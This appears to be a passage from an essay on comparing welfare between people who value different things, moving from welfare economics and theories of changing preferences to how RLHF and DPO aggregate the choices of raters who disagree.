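| B | 2 and 8 | 2 and 3 | 14 | 11 |
| C | 5 and 0 | 6 and 2 | 15 | 12 |
| D | 5 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 16 | 9 |

Suppose food can be divided between Makena and Laurence in four ways, A, B, C and D. B is better than A because Makena, who has more of everything in A, gives Laurence a portion of meat. C is better than B because both prefer it. D is better than C because Laurence, who has more of everything in C, gives Makena a portion of fish. But both prefer A to D. Each transfer takes food from the person who likes it more and gives it to the person who likes it less. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) calls this conflict the "indexing dilemma".

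Decancq and colleagues keep respect for preferences and restrict the transfer principle. Their restricted principle applies only when two people already have the best they could want in everything except income. It then requires society to approve a transfer of income from the richer person to the poorer one.

In 1988 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised a related objection to money-metric utility. They showed that it isn't generally concave, so successive equal additions to what a person has don't always raise it by smaller amounts. A planner who uses it may therefore reject transfers from rich to poor, even while giving some priority to people who are badly off.

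Suppose everyone buys bread until they have enough and then spends the rest of their money on opera. An opera ticket costs $50 today but $100 at the reference prices, while bread costs the same at both. The government takes $50 from a rich opera-goer, who misses one performance, and gives it to a poor neighbour, who buys bread. The opera-goer's money-metric utility falls by $100 and the neighbour's rises by $50. A planner who adds up money-metric utilities will oppose the transfer, and so will one who gives the neighbour's gains less than twice the weight of the opera-goer's losses.

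Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that economists shouldn't judge social welfare by money-metric utility, and Adler and Decancq report that this did much to discourage its use. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet drew the opposite conclusion. Only rules that give absolute priority to whoever is worst off count every transfer from rich to poor as an improvement, and the two took this result as an argument for such rules. But these rules also rank a tiny benefit for the worst-off person above an enormous benefit for everyone else, which is a serious drawback in a way of measuring welfare.

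Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, require a planner to approve a transfer from rich to poor only if it preserves the efficiency of the distribution. They prove that this requirement, along with some basic conditions, leads to a standard social welfare function based on money-metric utilities. The restriction is sensible when a transfer would take Makena's meat and give it to Laurence, who hardly wants it. It is less convincing for the opera-goer's neighbour, who does want the bread. That transfer looks wasteful only because the reference price of opera is twice the actual price. Using today's prices as the reference would avoid this, but a policy that changed prices would bring the problem back.

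### Who counts as worst off in Germany?

Decancq and Neumann tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice. They used the 2010 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey of about 20,000 people, and analysed the 14,027 who were at least 25 years old and had given all the necessary information. They described each life by income, health and whether the person was unemployed, and then measured welfare in five ways:

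- income, adjusted for the size of the household;
- a composite index that weighted income, health and employment in the same way for everyone;
- life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10;
- equivalent income, with perfect health and not being unemployed as the reference;
- vNM utility, rescaled between a low and a high landmark as Adler suggests.

Because the survey didn't ask people what they would pay for good health, Decancq and Neumann inferred it from life satisfaction. They estimated the value of good health as the loss of income that would lower people's satisfaction as much as poor health does. They adjusted for age, education and personality, since these may affect people's answers without changing their preferences.

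They then looked at the 9.2% of people who scored lowest on each measure.

| Worst off by | Average monthly income (€) | Health (0–100) | Unemployed | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 619 | 71 | 33% | 18% |
| Composite index | 980 | 59 | 70% | 32% |
| Life satisfaction | 1,317 | 58 | 17% | 30% |
| Equivalent income | 1,125 | 37 | 24% | 59% |
| vNM utility | 1,166 | 37 | 22% | 57% |
| Whole sample | 1,705 | 76 | 6% | 16% |

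If the measures had agreed, the same 9.2% of people would have been worst off on all five. Only 0.87% were, while more than 24% were worst off on at least one. A government that wanted to help the worst-off tenth of Germans would help mainly unemployed people if it used the composite index, and mainly disabled people if it used equivalent income. Researchers have also found that the worst-off group depends on the measure in Russia and Colombia, according to *Does going beyond income make a difference?*

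Mostly the same people were in the bottom group on equivalent income and on vNM utility, with 7.4% of the sample in the bottom group on both. Decancq and Neumann used the same estimated preferences for both measures, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. They also had no data on how people choose between lotteries over lives, so they relied on a survey question about willingness to take risks.

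A bigger limitation is that Decancq and Neumann estimated preferences for groups instead of individuals. The value of income could vary only with whether a person was male, lived with a partner, and was between 45 and 60. If Paul and Rob were single men of the same age, the method would assign them identical preferences. Decancq and Neumann suggest that averaging may usefully launder preferences that are too idiosyncratic. But if we replace Paul's view of his own life with the average view of single men, we no longer defer to Paul. The results show that even coarse differences in preferences can change who counts as worst off, but they don't show how to compare people whose values differ as much as Paul's and Rob's.

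### Inequality among people who have the same things

Decancq and colleagues (2016) studied how much of the inequality in a country comes from differences in preferences. They used nine waves of a Russian household survey between 1995 and 2005, with 53,873 observations. They measured spending, health, housing, unemployment and wage arrears (wages not paid on time), which were common in Russia in the late 1990s. They then used answers about life satisfaction to estimate preferences for 16 groups, defined by age, sex, education and whether people lived in the countryside.

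Decancq and colleagues calculated each person's equivalent income and measured inequality with the mean logarithmic deviation, which is zero when everyone's equivalent income is the same. For 2005 it was 1.21. When they gave everyone the same average preferences but left people's circumstances unchanged, it fell to 0.81. Part of the difference arose because people in poor housing tended to care more about housing. When they instead reassigned preferences at random, inequality also fell, but by less.

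Decancq and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving everyone the same average circumstances but leaving their preferences unchanged. The index was still 0.42. A standard measure of inequality, based only on what people have, would be zero here. They think the remaining inequality is real, because the same circumstances can suit one person better than another.

If everyone in a country had poor health and good housing, the people who cared most about health might well be worse off than the rest. But the figure of 0.42 depends on the choice of reference circumstances. Decancq and colleagues used perfect health, high-quality housing, no unemployment and no wage arrears. If they had used average circumstances instead, everyone in this imaginary Russia would already be in the reference state with the same income. They would all have the same equivalent income, and the index would be zero, even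 though their preferences were unchanged. We can therefore accept that preferences affect inequality without accepting any particular estimate of how much.

### Asking people for the weights

Health, income and housing are only a few of the things people care about. In 2014 the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot proposed a much broader index in the *American Economic Review*. They collected more than a hundred aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, including pleasure, freedom from anxiety, and people getting the rewards and punishments they deserve. In their surveys, people choose between two hypothetical options, each of which would improve or worsen a few aspects of life, and say how strongly they prefer the one they choose. The index is

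*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *w*₁ is a person's current level of the first aspect, and *v*₁ is how much a small improvement in it matters compared with improvements in the others.

Researchers usually choose the weights in such an index themselves, so taking them from people's preferences is an advance. The weights also cover things nobody can buy. But Benjamin and his co-authors acknowledge that the scale of each person's index is arbitrary, as it is for a utility function. The index may help us judge whether Rob's life is improving, but we can't use it to judge whether he is better off than Paul.

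The index is also hard to construct even for one person. A hundred aspects with four levels each can combine in about 10⁶⁰ ways, and the weights may change from one combination to another. For example, a person who becomes seriously ill may come to value calm more and achievement less. To keep the number of questions manageable, Benjamin and his co-authors asked only about changes from people's present situations and assumed that the weights stay constant for small changes. They also pooled many respondents' answers as if one person had given them all. They recognised that pooling is hard to justify in theory, and suggested separate weights for different demographic groups.

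A shorter list makes the task easier. The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists developed for adults, covers five things that people may be able to have: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, so there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Scores run from 0 for someone at the bottom level of all five to 1 for someone at the top level of all five, so people can be compared. But comparing them this way assumes that everyone at the top is equally well off, and the weights on the five things come from the choices of the population as a whole. If Paul would gladly give up stability for achievement and most people wouldn't, his score will reflect their priorities instead of his own.

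## Do changing values call for a different definition of welfare?

So far, Paul has always wanted to paint and Rob has always wanted to succeed at the bank. But people's values change. Suppose that in his thirties Paul makes friends with bankers, spends less and less time in the studio, and finds by forty that he cares about competition and success and no longer sees the point of art. He takes a job at the bank and does well. At thirty he would have said this life was worse for him than painting in poverty, but at forty he says it is better. He now disagrees with his younger self just as he used to disagree with Rob.

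Bykvist discusses a similar case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022). A young person prefers their adventurous life to the quiet one they expect in old age, but in old age they prefer the quiet life. We could say that the adventurous life was better for them when they were young and the quiet one is better for them now that they are old. But then we couldn't say whether their life had improved. Idealising their preferences needn't help, because what someone would want with full information depends partly on what kind of person they are, and that can change too.

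The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he treats a person facing such a choice as a collective of selves with different values. This makes the parallel with Paul and Rob explicit, but it also raises the same difficulty, because to combine what Paul's selves want, we need to know how much painting mattered to him at thirty compared with how much banking matters to him at forty.

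### Voorhoeve's dilemma

Some changes in preference don't make it harder to compare welfare. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but then comes to prefer steak. She still thinks the better dinner is the one she will enjoy more, so we can compare the dinners by that standard both before and after the change. Paul's change is different because it affects his view of what makes a life good.

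Voorhoeve argues that people care about which values they have as well as about satisfying them. A committed artist wants to go on appreciating art, and a good friend will take steps to stay fond of the other person. Someone happy to adopt whatever preferences were easiest to satisfy couldn't be committed to anything. A preference-satisfaction theory should therefore count Paul's extended preferences, including his preference between being a painter who values art and being a banker who values success.

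Voorhoeve represents these preferences on a scale from zero to one. While Paul has an artist's values, he rates his life as a struggling artist at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3. Once he has become that banker, he rates the banker's life at 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, we leave out his interest in shaping his own future values. By this measure, his welfare rises from 0.8 to 1 when he changes, although at thirty he would have done a lot to prevent the change. Art school, which would preserve his love of art, also counts as worse for him than business school, which would replace that love with ambitions he can satisfy more easily.

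If we judge both lives by the preferences he has at thirty, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, and his interest in remaining an artist counts. But at forty he no longer has those preferences. If somebody then offered to turn him back into a struggling artist, we would have to call this a great improvement, even though he would think it a disaster.

A compromise has both problems. We might average Paul's preferences over his life, weighting each by how long he holds it. If he has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes that revive his taste for art could then count as making him better off, even if he sees no value in them.

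Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated Paul and that his surroundings haven't unduly limited him. If any of these things had happened, we might reasonably distrust his later view. Without such influences, it is hard to see why either his earlier or his later view should take priority.

The claim that Paul's welfare rises from 0.8 to 1 relies on the zero-one rule, and a preference theorist can avoid the dilemma by rejecting that rule. The theorist can then accept each of Paul's rankings, at thirty and at forty, as a ranking for Paul at that age, and say nothing about whether he is better off at forty. But then we can't say whether the biggest change in Paul's life was good for him.

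Saying nothing is particularly unsatisfying when someone has to choose. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with a desire to read about science, and he would abandon everyone and read happily for the rest of his life. He knows the pill would make him feel more satisfied over his lifetime. Most people in his position would surely refuse it, even if they were sure it would work. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) asks more generally whether it is as reasonable to fit our desires to the world as to fit the world to our desires. If welfare depended only on how well a person's life matched whatever preferences they ended up with, it is hard to see why changing our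 desires would be any less reasonable.

### Does it matter when someone has a preference?

Bykvist prefers to judge each period of a life by the person's attitude to it at the time. If Nagel's character rates youth at 4 while young and old age at 2 while old, then on this view youth was the better period. This holds even if the young person couldn't imagine being old and the old person has forgotten being young. The method also fits the idea that what is good for us must appeal to us when we have it.

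However, we have to know that the young person's 4 represents a stronger attitude than the old person's 2. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that we can compare the strength of attitudes at different times. If we doubled all the old person's numbers, the two periods would tie, so we need the missing *k* even within a single life. Bykvist thinks that favouring something fully includes finding the thought of it pleasant, so feelings might fix the scale, as in Williams's theory. But if Paul was a calm artist and became an excitable banker, his feelings could be stronger as a banker even if he didn't favour things more strongly.

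In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) objects that Bykvist treats two questions as one. Suppose someone dislikes being young but looks forward to old age, and in old age is content but hates to think of their youth.

| | Attitude to youth | Attitude to old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| When young | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| When old | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | −6 | 6 | |

Bykvist compares −2 with 4 and concludes that this life improved. Moreno thinks we should measure how well *off* the person is in each period by adding up their attitudes at the time, including those to the past and the future. Both rows come to 0, because the young person has something to hope for and the old person has something to regret, so the person is equally well off in both periods. Moreno measures how good each period is *for* the person by adding up all the attitudes they ever have to it, and by this measure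 old age is much better.

Moreno suspects that Bykvist's method seems right because we often don't mind what happens at other times. A young person who loves grapes, and expects to dislike them later, doesn't care whether they will have grapes in old age. But Paul at thirty does mind becoming a banker. By Moreno's method, he is worse off at thirty if he will later become one, so his interest in his future values counts after all. This improves on Bykvist's answer to Paul's case, but it gives us more attitudes to put on a common scale.

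Some philosophers doubt that past desires about the future matter at all. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who at 21 loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. By 30 he has lost all interest, and then his company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks living in Japan does not in itself benefit Gary. Choo also describes Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring how well. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well in the past. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at 50, even if she never finds out.

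Choo explains the difference with two principles: a person benefits only while they have the relevant desire, and only once the desired thing has happened. At fifty, Helen meets both conditions. Gary never meets both at once, because he no longer has the desire by the time he gets to Japan. Choo admits that people's intuitions about these cases differ.

If Choo is right, Paul's wish at thirty to spend his life painting wouldn't make painting at fifty good for him once he had stopped caring about it. Paul might reply that he wanted to go on painting whatever he came to want later. Choo accepts that people can have desires like this, such as a wish to take care of a spouse in old age even if they no longer want to by then, but denies that satisfying these desires benefits them. That seems right about Gary, but it is harder to accept for someone who has built a life around one aim. Even if we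 accept it, we still don't know whether Paul gained by changing.

Desires also change in strength from minute to minute. A furious driver may want to shout at another motorist more than a writer wants, on a given afternoon, to finish a book. If the benefit depends on how strong a desire is when it is satisfied, shouting does the driver more good than finishing the book does the writer. We could instead use the average strength of each desire and give extra weight to desires that last, so that finishing the book does more good. But on that view, if I want to go for a walk some time before sunset, I would do better to put it off, because I would have wanted it for longer. And if we also count desires that people have lost, Paul's long love of art could still outweigh his recent love of banking, which is why the evening classes counted as good for him.

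### Sour grapes and expensive tastes

Voorhoeve set aside people whose surroundings had limited them, but there are many such people. People form *adaptive preferences* by unconsciously scaling down their wants to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen pointed out that a landless labourer with no hope of a better life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick worker in India who did heavy work for less pay than the men and accepted this as the way things were. If welfare is getting what one wants, such people may seem to become better off by giving up hope.

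A preference theorist can answer much of this. People can be resigned to a situation without preferring it. The labourer would presumably still choose more food over less, and Jayamma higher pay over lower, even if neither expects it or complains. Deference then implies that more food and higher pay would be better for them. The objection is much stronger against measures of satisfaction, such as the one on which the Icelander and the Sierra Leonean gave the same score.

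The harder cases are people whose preferences have also adapted to their circumstances, like a woman who would now refuse an education because she has learned to think it unsuitable for her. The theorist can ask what she would prefer if she had grown up with more options. But adapting isn't always a mistake. A pianist who loses a hand may come to love teaching, and we wouldn't judge the pianist's life by the old ambition. To discount the woman's preference and accept the pianist's, we need to know which limits on a life are unfair or damaging. We can't learn this by asking the woman, because she accepts the limits on her own life.

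Expensive tastes raise the opposite problem. Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis living in a society that gives everyone equal welfare. Louis deliberately acquires a taste for luxuries such as plovers' eggs and old claret. Ordinary food then no longer satisfies him, so the society would have to give him extra money to restore his welfare to everyone else's level. Dworkin took this as a reason for justice to be concerned with people's resources instead of their welfare.

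The preference theorist can reply that this is an objection to equalising welfare, and leaves open what welfare is. Perhaps Louis is worse off on ordinary food, but his neighbours don't owe him claret because he chose to acquire the taste. This seems a good reply, but it isn't obvious that Louis is worse off. He may think that a life of refined taste is better even when he can't afford to satisfy it, just as Paul at thirty would rather struggle as an artist than prosper as a banker. So he may have gained by the preferences he had before he acquired the taste. To say that he has lost, we have to compare his satisfaction with ordinary food before and after the change, which a preference theory has trouble doing.

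### Lists of goods

An objective list theorist can avoid asking which of Paul's preferences counts. Paul at thirty and Paul at forty are each as well off as their share of the listed goods makes them. In Adler and Decancq's notation, a list that ignores preferences altogether satisfies

*w(a, R)* = *w(a\*, R\*)* whenever *a* = *a\**.

Two people with the same goods are equally well off, however different their preferences are. This allows the theorist to count anyone with more of every good as better off, which we can't always do if we defer to preferences. If each person has more of some goods than the other, the theorist needs to weight the goods to compare the two people.

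Suppose the list contains only income and free time, each scored out of 10. Paul the painter scores 2 for income and 8 for free time, and Rob scores 9 and 3. If the two goods count equally, Paul averages 5 and Rob averages 6, so Rob is better off. If free time counts double, Paul averages (2 + 16)/3 = 6 and Rob averages (9 + 6)/3 = 5, so Paul is better off. A list can also rank another life above the one Paul prefers for himself. If a job at the bank would also give him 9 and 3, with equal weights he would be better off taking it, even though he knows all the facts and would rather paint.

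Leaving achievement off the list might seem unfair to Paul, since achievement is what he cares about. James Griffin's list does include accomplishment, and Adler and Decancq note that something counts as a person's accomplishment only if that person prefers it. A list that includes such goods will match people's own judgments more often. But we then have to compare how much Paul and Rob have each accomplished, when they value different kinds of accomplishment.

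Philosophers also disagree about what belongs on the list. John Finnis includes religion, George Sher includes having children, and Griffin includes neither. The weights are even less settled. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory that supplies them. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses averages, and other researchers set the weights with a statistical algorithm. Visitors to the OECD's Better Life Index website can set their own priorities for eleven aspects of life and see how countries compare.

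Adler and Decancq suggest that whoever is judging welfare could use their own ranking of bundles of goods. This gives a complete and consistent measure, but it defers to the judge instead of the people whose welfare is being judged, so if Rob were the judge, his values would determine how well Paul's life is going.

Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach is less intrusive because it also counts what people have the opportunity to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have eaten. If the bank would hire Paul, the job is an opportunity he has, and nobody needs to tell him he ought to take it. Nussbaum defends a specific list of capabilities, including bodily health, play, affiliation with others and control over one's environment, while Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to democratic discussion.

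But opportunities are only part of how well a life goes. If Paul and Rob could each have been either a painter or a banker, they had the same opportunities, but one of them may still be miserable. When their opportunities differ, we also need to know whether the chance to paint is worth more than the chance to work at the bank, and they will disagree about that too.

List theorists have an answer to this problem that preference theorists can't give. They can say that there is a fact about how much free time matters, and that some of the people who disagree about it are wrong. If that is true, there is also a fact about who is better off, even if the correct weights are difficult to find and nobody can prove the answer. The drawback is that, as with Heathwood's carpenter, the standard may mean nothing to the person living the life.

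### Goods that most people can recognise

Voorhoeve hopes to avoid this drawback. A society whose members disagree about the good life needs a public standard of welfare for questions of justice. Voorhoeve thinks the standard should give weight to what each person wants and shouldn't treat any one view of the good life as superior. Arneson believed preference satisfaction did both, since it makes the good "an empty basket" that each person fills. Because of the dilemma about changing values, Voorhoeve instead suggests a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important.

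Some of the goods are specific, such as health, leisure and wealth. Others are broad, such as developing one's abilities, leading the life one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main endeavours. The list also includes whatever generally enables people to keep or develop the values they want to have, so art school now counts as a benefit for Paul at thirty.

Critics usually object that one list with one set of weights doesn't fully respect each person's view of their own welfare. Voorhoeve replies that no preference-based measure can do so once values change, and that a list may be as close as we can get. This reply works against anyone who claims that the preference theory respects everybody completely, but it doesn't show that a list gets closer. Many people keep roughly the same values for most of their lives, and a preference-based measure can match how they rank their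 own situations when a list often won't.

The proposal also needs more agreement than it first seems to. People must at least accept that everything on the list is good, and a hermit who thinks that wealth corrupts won't. If one person's objection is enough to remove a good, the list will soon be empty, but if we ignore the hermit, we treat other people's view of the good life as superior to his. People must also agree on how much each good counts. Paul and Rob can both recognise money and free time as goods and still disagree about which of them is better off. Broad items, such as success in one's main endeavour, need further judgements. If Paul has sold three paintings and Rob runs a small branch of the bank, someone has to decide which of them has succeeded more.

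None of this rules out a *public* standard. A council can vote on the weights, and those who lose may accept the result as fair, much as they accept a tax they voted against. Voorhoeve's list would be useful to such a council, partly because it stays the same when somebody's values change. But the council would be voting on how to compare people, and its vote can't make Rob better off than Paul.

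### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson argued in 2009 that economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare without holding that welfare consists in satisfying them. On their account, people usually prefer something because they think it is good for them, and they can be wrong. But if people are choosing with their own interests in mind, know the relevant facts and are good judges of what benefits them, their preferences are good evidence of it.

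On this view, Ron's preference for the wrong medicine is poor evidence of his welfare because he has his facts wrong, and the donor's preference for giving away a fortune is poor evidence because it isn't about the donor's own interests. Changing values also become less puzzling. Paul's preferences at thirty and at forty are like the testimony of a witness who changes his story, and we can ask how much to believe each version without having to decide which one determines his welfare.

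Fumagalli objected that we need a theory of welfare to judge this evidence. Hausman and McPherson answer that everyday beliefs are enough. We know that health, friends and enjoyment are normally good for people, and we can check preferences against these beliefs without a theory. Similarly, we can tell that a film critic is reliable without a theory of what makes films good, if the critic usually praises films admired by everyone who has seen them.

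That is a reasonable defence for cases like Ron's, but it doesn't help when the critics have different tastes and there are no films they both admire. To learn from Paul's and Rob's preferences which of them is better off, we need to know what their preferences are evidence of. If welfare is pleasure, we should ask how much each of them enjoys his days. If it includes achievement, we should look at Paul's paintings and Rob's career, and decide how much each is worth. The evidential view is compatible with either account of welfare, so Paul and Rob can both accept it and still disagree about which of them has the better life.

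## What does an AI system learn from people who disagree?

Developers of AI chatbots also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, they usually train it further on human judgements, a process they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
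2. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. They train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually without letting it move too far from the original model.

Suppose someone asks the chatbot whether to give up a secure job to paint. Answer A advises keeping the job, and answer B advises leaving it. Rob prefers A and Paul prefers B, but the reward model gives each answer only one score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes these scores as the utilities of a "mythical user", who may not resemble any actual rater.

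Paul and Rob are judging advice given to someone else, so, as in the scope problem, their choices aren't direct evidence of their own welfare. But a developer who wants to satisfy raters on average still has to compare how strong Paul's and Rob's preferences are.

### One score for everyone

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *d* is a rater's utility for A minus their utility for B, the chance that they choose A is

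*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

An indifferent rater chooses A half the time. We can also run the formula backwards, and work out *d* from how often people choose A:

*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Now suppose 60% of raters are like Rob and prefer A by 2 units, while 40% are like Paul and prefer B by 5 units.

| Raters | Share | Preference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Rob | 60% | A by 2 | 88.1% |
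| Like Paul | 40% | B by 5 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | B by 0.8 on average | 53.1% |

B has the higher average utility, because A's utility minus B's averages (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 5) = −0.8. But raters choose A about 53% of the time, because (0.6 × 0.881) + (0.4 × 0.007) = 0.531. To predict this, the reward model has to score A about 0.125 higher than B, and a chatbot that maximises the score will recommend keeping the job. Hiring more raters of the same two kinds in the same proportions wouldn't help, since they would also choose A about 53% of the time.

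Paul's side loses because its members can choose B at most 100% of the time. If they preferred B by 5,000 units instead of 5, A's share of choices would fall only to 52.8%, and A would still get the higher score.

The loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores predict the choices, makes a mild majority beat a passionate minority, even if nobody at the company chose that outcome. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining preferences, often without anyone examining whether the rules are good.

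### What is a unit?

In this example, "units" measure how erratically people choose. A more general formula replaces *d* with *β* × *d*, where *β* is how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences. Developers normally use the same *β* for everyone, and so assume that two people who waver equally between A and B have the same amount at stake.

Suppose instead that Paul's side prefers B by only 1 unit but has a *β* of 5. They still choose B 99.3% of the time, because 5 × 1 = 5. But the average preference is now (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.8 in favour of A, so the better answer changes from B to A even though everyone's choices stay the same. The ratio between people's *β*s is the missing *k* in another form, so assuming a shared *β* is another normalisation. Like counting just noticeable differences, it gives more weight to people who distinguish more reliably between options.

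A defender could plausibly argue that one person facing similar questions tends to choose more reliably when more is at stake, but there are exceptions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Almost everyone will also prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both choices are nearly unanimous, so the formula makes the two improvements about equally important. The link between reliability and stakes is even weaker when comparing different people, since one rater may waver more than another only because they are tired.

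### The Borda count again

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, this kind of training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. If raters never make mistakes, it is essentially the average of the rank scores we tried in the warehouse example. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater is.

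In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A few students need this information badly. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would produce higher average utility.

Under the Borda count, the learned scores still rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the scores can misrank answers even when most choices between any two answers favour the one with higher average utility. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always win.

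Borda counts also depend on which alternatives the raters see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO follows the Borda count too. They estimated people's utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and tested whether showing some options more often could change the order of the Borda counts. It could for 306 questions, and for 136 of those the top option changed. In half of the 306 cases, a fairly modest change in how often each option appeared was enough. Option D had a similar effect on Ann and Ben's equal-variance scores.

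The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three types of reader, all equally common, judge summaries of different lengths.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility. But two of the three types slightly prefer them to short ones, so they beat short ones 50.3% of the time, and they beat long ones equally often. The reward model therefore gives medium summaries the highest score.

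Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree or are applying different standards. The researchers trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13% and made the model only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

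This is a sensible precaution when one side's concern is safety. It is less helpful for Paul and Rob, because both pieces of career advice would get a wide range of scores. A cautious system would choose the answer whose worst scores were less bad, but we would still need to know whether a bad score from Paul means as much as a bad score from Rob.

### How much average utility can training lose?

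Gölz and colleagues measured how badly training can go wrong when people differ. In their model, every rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same *β*. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible.

They proved that if each rater makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

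(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)),

however many raters there are. This is about 1.08 when *β* is 1, and about 2.5 when *β* is 5.

To see why, let *β* be 5, and suppose that just under a fifth of raters get a utility of 1 from a special answer and 0 from every other answer. The rest get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. The other answers also win half their comparisons with each other, since everyone is indifferent between them. Every pair of answers is therefore split evenly, and no method can identify the special answer from the data, even though its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

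The limit gets worse as *β* rises, so more reliable raters can leave us worse informed. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a high *β* makes choices follow the order of people's utilities more closely. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show which options they prefer but not how strongly they prefer them.

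Nash learning from human feedback does as well as this limit allows. Developers skip the scores and treat training as a game between two chatbots, each trained to give answers that raters prefer to the other's. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the solution as a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with any rival. Standard training has a higher distortion. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound on it is about 6.4 when *β* is 5 and there is no limit on how far the chatbot may move from the original model.

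The distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with *β* when there is a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the original model. Suppose raters mostly compare answers *a* and *b* with a third answer *c*, which the original model hardly ever gives. The scores for *a* and *b* then depend mainly on how each does against *c*, and may put them in the wrong order. The chatbot can't move far enough to give *c* often, so it has to choose between *a* and *b*, even though their scores are the least reliable.

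These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may do much less damage. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated training from people's ratings of four coffees, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, and giving different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. But Nash learning, the best method for the worst case, can still choose wrongly when the options are simple. Given only the two pieces of career advice, it recommends A because A wins 53% of the time.

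### Giving strong preferences their due

Standard training gives least weight to the people who are surest of their choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive this for the case in which utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features and the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The learned preference is then a weighted average of the raters' preferences, and each rater's weight is the average of

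*p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is their chance of choosing the first answer in a pair. For the career advice, this quantity is about 0.105 for people like Rob and 0.007 for people like Paul. Someone who was completely certain about every pair would have no weight at all.

Aouad and colleagues' alternative, the sign estimator, changes only the loss function. It counts how often the scores put the chosen answer first and ignores the size of the gap. The answer that most people choose in each pair should therefore get the higher score. That answer also has the higher average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose half the raters preferred A by 2 and half preferred B by 5. The average would be 1.5 in favour of B, with each group 3.5 away from it. Raters would choose A only 44% of the time, so the estimator would correctly rank B higher.

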